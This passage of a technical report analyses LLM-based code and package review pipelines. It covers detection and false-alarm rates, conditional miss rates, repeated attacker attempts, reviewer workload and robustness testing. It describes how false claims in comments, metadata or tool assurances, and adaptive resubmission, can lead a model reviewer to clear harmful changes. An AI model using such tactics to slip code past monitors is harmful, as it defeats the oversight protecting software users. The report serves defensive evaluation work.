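Letting the model decide which warnings to dismiss helps when it dismisses many false ones and few correct ones. Thornton cites a 2025 system, SAST-Genius, in which an LLM removed 91% of a static analyser's false alarms. But that figure covers only false warnings, and an attack that exploits the model's confidence makes it dismiss more of the correct ones. If the attacker can make the model dismiss every correct warning, the static analyser adds nothing to the screening.

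Blocking a change on every warning isn't practical when the rules are broad. The DONAPI paper reports that the rule-based scanner GuardDog flagged 49,070 of the 420,395 npm packages from May 2023, more than one in nine. In a hand-checked sample of the flagged packages, only about 6 in 1,000 were malicious. In a separate test, 972 of GuardDog's 1,052 correct detections rested solely on a scripts entry in package.json, which many benign packages also have.

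DONAPI, which looks at sequences of actions, flagged 792 packages in the same month. Its makers confirmed 148 as malicious and could not check another 83 because the code was obfuscated. The makers of one of the tools produced this comparison, but the difference between a broad rule and a narrower one is very large.

An operator can therefore let only narrow results block code. A package that reads access keys during installation and sends them to an unknown server should stay blocked even if a model judges the code safe. A routine that gives a different answer from its trusted version should also stay blocked unless a person approves the difference. Broader warnings, such as the presence of an installation script, can go to the model. The pipeline should require support from a test or a person before the model can dismiss one, as it would before letting metadata clear a flag.

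Blocking also has to be quick to reverse, because even a well-tuned detector makes mistakes. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, using a detector tuned to a 0.1% false-alarm rate. On average, the detector found 2.48 malicious packages a day and wrongly flagged about two harmless ones. If PyPI had automatically blocked every flagged package, someone would have had to unblock packages for about two honest publishers a day.

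A correct result may protect nobody if the tool cannot block the package. For example, npm left the fake style checker available after Package Analysis had flagged it.

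## Testing a combined defence and counting its cost

A harmful change gets through a pipeline only if every check lets it through. For a reviewer model followed by other checks, the pipeline's miss rate is

P(all miss) = P(model misses) × P(checks miss | model misses)

The last term is a conditional miss rate, the share of harmful changes missed by the model that the later checks also miss. The checks' overall miss rate can replace it only if their errors are independent of the model's.

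*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives real figures for a model and human reviewers. Its dataset has 1,000 code changes from public repositories, each with a bug that someone later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in and missed the other half. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its five top-ranked comments.

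Claude's miss rate was therefore 28.1% overall but 35.8% on bugs that people had missed. If Claude and the human reviewers missed bugs independently, both would miss 14% of the bugs (50% × 28.1%). In fact, both missed 17.9% (50% × 35.8%).

The 50% comes from how the researchers built the set, which also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. The set contains ordinary bugs, and the models' errors would probably overlap more on code written to look right to any reader. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, all the models accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

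Six of the strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so they had opened the file in about nine in ten of the reviews where they missed the bug. The models spent only 8% of their steps running code. A check that always runs the code might catch some of the bugs that they misread.

If an attacker finds a change that the model reliably clears, the model's miss rate rises to 100% and only the later checks still protect the pipeline. Their conditional miss rate is the share of the model's misses that they also clear, and measuring it precisely takes many examples. If a model misses 100 of 500 harmful test changes and the later checks clear 5 of those 100, the conditional miss rate is 5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

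### Repeated attempts

Even a pipeline with a low miss rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through the pipeline, the chance that at least one gets through is 14% after three attempts and 64% after 20. To keep that chance at 5% over 20 attempts, the pipeline could let through only about 0.26% of attempts.

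Real attempts aren't fully independent. If a pipeline always clears the same 5% of harmful changes, resubmitting a blocked one won't get it through. An attacker who learns from each rejection can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

The formula also assumes that attackers face no penalty for a failed attempt. If the first confirmed attack leads to a permanent ban, the attacker's chance of success stays at 5%. Such a ban is realistic for a package that steals passwords, because nobody uploads one by accident. But a missing permission check looks the same whether the contributor was malicious or careless, and maintainers can't ban everyone who makes a mistake.

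An operator can instead limit submissions, for instance by sending a change to a person after three security rejections. The number of honest changes this affects depends on whether the same ones are flagged each time. If the pipeline flags 1% of harmless submissions at random, one honest change in a million will get three false alarms in a row, but if it always flags the same 1%, one in a hundred will. Attackers can avoid a limit on each account by opening new accounts. A limit on each component would stop that, but an attacker could then use up the attempts that honest contributors need.

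A project can use its trust in a contributor to decide how many attempts they get and how much extra checking their changes receive. Newcomers then wait longer, and an attacker who steals a trusted account gets its privileges, as in the tj-actions breach. A good record should therefore never exempt a change from the mandatory checks.

Less detailed feedback gives an attacker less to learn from, but an honest contributor can't learn what to fix from a bare rejection. The pipeline could send the full report to a maintainer, who decides what to pass on, though this takes the maintainer's time. Neither limits nor vague feedback helps much if the attacker can run the same reviewer privately.

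### The alarm workload

Someone also has to review the alarms. In the earlier illustration, 20 of 10,000 weekly changes were deceptive, and running everything exposed 12 of them. If the pipeline also flags 1% of the 9,980 harmless changes, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 11% of alarms are real (12 / 112).

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that five developers and code reviewers at the technology company Tencent estimated that it takes about 10 minutes to check an alarm from a static analyser. A second person rechecks every alarm that the first considers false, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes. The table applies these times to the illustration.

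| False-alarm rate | Alarms per week | Share that are real | Reviewer hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 | 55% | 5 |
| 1% | 112 | 11% | 35 |
| 5% | 511 | 2% | 168 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, catching each deceptive change takes nearly three hours of work. Catching 16 of the 20 instead of 12 would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 14%, so lowering the false-alarm rate would reduce the workload far more.

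Estimates from five people are weak evidence, and those people were dealing with ordinary bugs in their own company's code. A deceptive change could take longer to judge because it looks correct. Even so, the five minutes per case assumed in earlier illustrations was probably too low.

A model can filter the alarms before a person sees them. Du and colleagues tested a filter that combines an LLM with static analysis. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real ones, for at most 12 cents and about a minute per alarm. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports that a similar filter cut average triage time by 91%.

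Claude Opus 4 removed 94% of false alarms and kept 88% of real ones. At those rates, the filter would reduce the 112 alarms to about 17, which would take four hours to check, but it would also discard one or two of the 12 real alarms. That loss could be much larger for code that also deceives the filter.

### Human review as the last step

A human reviewer may have information that the pipeline lacks, such as whether anyone asked for the change. In Yang and colleagues' set, human reviewers had caught 36% of the bugs that Claude missed. But they did relatively better on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs, so they may catch a smaller share of what the model misses in security screening.

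Those reviewers had not seen Claude's comments. In a pipeline, a person usually sees the model's verdict first and may then make the same mistake. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) quotes a developer who worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported every problem. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which LLM-written reviews led expert developers to find more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

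*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people may accept a model's detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions without checking them. An error in a description could then cause mistakes in every later stage that relies on it. The paper proposes a design for code review but does not measure how often this happens.

Reviewers may also tire and start dismissing real alarms. When only 11% of alarms are real, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right 89% of the time and gets little warning of the mistakes. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real alarms, the number of catches falls from 12 to nine. Tencent's second check should recover some of the dismissed alarms, but the second reviewer sees the first one's reasons and may accept them too easily.

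Liu and Gao cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A code reviewer could record a verdict based on the code and the dynamic check's results before opening the model's explanation. This takes more time per alarm but keeps the person's judgement more independent of the model's. An operator could also mix known harmful examples into the queue to measure how often reviewers miss them.

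Reviewers who see only alarms can't catch the eight deceptive changes that didn't raise one. Reading all 10,000 changes at 10 minutes each would take 1,667 hours a week, or about 42 full-time reviewers. Reading a random 200 of the cleared changes would take 33 hours a week and include one of the missed changes about every six weeks.

It makes more sense to choose changes by the damage they could do, regardless of the model's confidence. Examples include changes that handle passwords, alter permissions or run during installation. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that an accountable person make the final decision on consequential changes.

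### How to test the pipeline

To test resistance to false claims, an evaluator should screen the same harmful code with and without the claim. The test should also include harmless code with the same claims, because otherwise a defence that flags every reassuring comment would score well.

Altered routines need a different comparison because the alteration changes what the code does. The evaluator should include the original routine and a harmless rewrite that looks unusual but behaves like the original. A defence that flags anything unfamiliar will raise false alarms on the rewrite.

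With matched versions, the evaluator can count how many verdicts switch in each direction. If the deception has no effect, both directions are equally likely, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Thornton calculates that this probability is 0.2% for ten new misses and no new detections, and 6% for five new misses and no new detections. A small test can therefore reveal a large effect but easily miss a modest one. Repeating reviews without the deception shows how many verdicts switch at random.

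The final test should use code and types of deception that the designers haven't seen, because a defence's gains may not carry over to new cases. When Liu and Gao told a model to treat a tool's assurances as claims to verify, accuracy rose by 18 points on the functions used in their main study, but the gain did not hold up on new ones. Checking each claim in a separate model call and showing the reviewer the refuted claims worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 unseen pairs of functions, with no loss when the assurances were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

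The test should also include an adaptive attacker with a fixed number of submissions and specified feedback after each. The attacker should face the whole pipeline, including dynamic checks and submission limits. Reporting the attacker's success after one, five and 20 attempts would show how quickly the protection weakens over repeated attempts.

*SoK*, the 2025 review, reports a weak link between accuracy and robustness, so a model's accuracy on ordinary code can't replace this test. That finding is based on only six LLMs and UniXcoder, an older and smaller type of model trained to detect vulnerabilities. UniXcoder was the most accurate on ordinary code and the second most robust. A robustness score can also make a weak model look better than it is. In C++, GPT-4o's accuracy rose under attack, largely because it had started so low on one of the tests.

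Results also become outdated quickly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the share of bugs caught rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 between February and July 2026. A prompt asking for a more comprehensive review improved results by about five percentage points with three older models but did not help with Opus 5. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code than on public projects. An operator therefore has to test current models on its own code.

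The report should give detection and false-alarm rates together for each type of deception. It should also record every check's verdict on every change, so readers can calculate the conditional miss rates.

### Comparing the defences

The table compares each defence by the errors it addresses, the evidence for it and its costs.

| Defence | Error addressed | Strength of evidence | What remains | Computation and delay | False alarms and lost context |
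|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Both false claims and misread code | Mixed for claims; one failed test for altered routines | Most misread routines | Almost none | Effect on false alarms unknown; no context lost |
| Removing metadata and comments | False claims | Good against existing attacks; untested against attackers who know about it | Misread code | Almost none | Probably more false alarms; honest explanations lost |
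| Code-only review whose flags metadata can't remove | False claims | Limited; the main test had no harmless code | Misread code | Two model calls | At worst, the sum of both reviews' false alarms; no context lost |
| Retraining | Either, depending on the examples | Indirect; no known test on altered routines | New kinds of routine and claim | High initial cost, little per review | Some loss of accuracy; the model may ignore true evidence |
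| Calibration and abstention | Mistakes the model is unsure about | Moderate for ordinary mistakes; poor for confident ones | Confident errors | Low for one score, high for repeated runs | More cases for people to check; no context lost |
| Ensemble that blocks on any flag | Errors the reviewers don't share | Modest gains on ordinary code; untested on deceptive code | Shared errors | One call per reviewer; the slowest sets the delay | False alarms add up; no context lost |
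| Static analysis | Flaws that match a rule | Good on simple programs; weak on more varied code | Flaws without a rule | Usually low | Many false alarms from broad rules; wider context often missing |
| Mandatory dynamic check | Misread behaviour and false claims about it | Good for malware that acts early; little for vulnerable code | Behaviour the run doesn't trigger | Minutes of machine time, plus setup | Few from narrow rules; intent not visible |
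| Limits on attempts | Success through repetition | Calculation only | Attacks that pass early | Almost none, but honest contributors may wait | No new alarms; vague feedback withholds useful detail |
| Human review | Errors the person and model don't share | Moderate for ordinary bugs; little for deceptive code | Shared errors and fatigue | 10 to 20 minutes per alarm | Can remove false alarms and add missing context |

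Similar gains can have very different costs. Yang and colleagues found that combining five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of bugs caught from 57.3% to 62.0%, but it also raised the average cost per change from $1.77 to $9.77 and the average time from about four and a half minutes to 25 minutes. Asking a single reviewer for more comprehensive findings raised the share to 62.7% and cost slightly less than the original single review.

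That prompt also raised the average number of findings per review from 3.1 to 4.6. Every change in the set contained a known bug, so the test can't measure how many harmless changes either method would flag. If the extra findings were mostly false alarms, the cheaper method could cost more overall, because checking one false alarm at Tencent takes 20 minutes.
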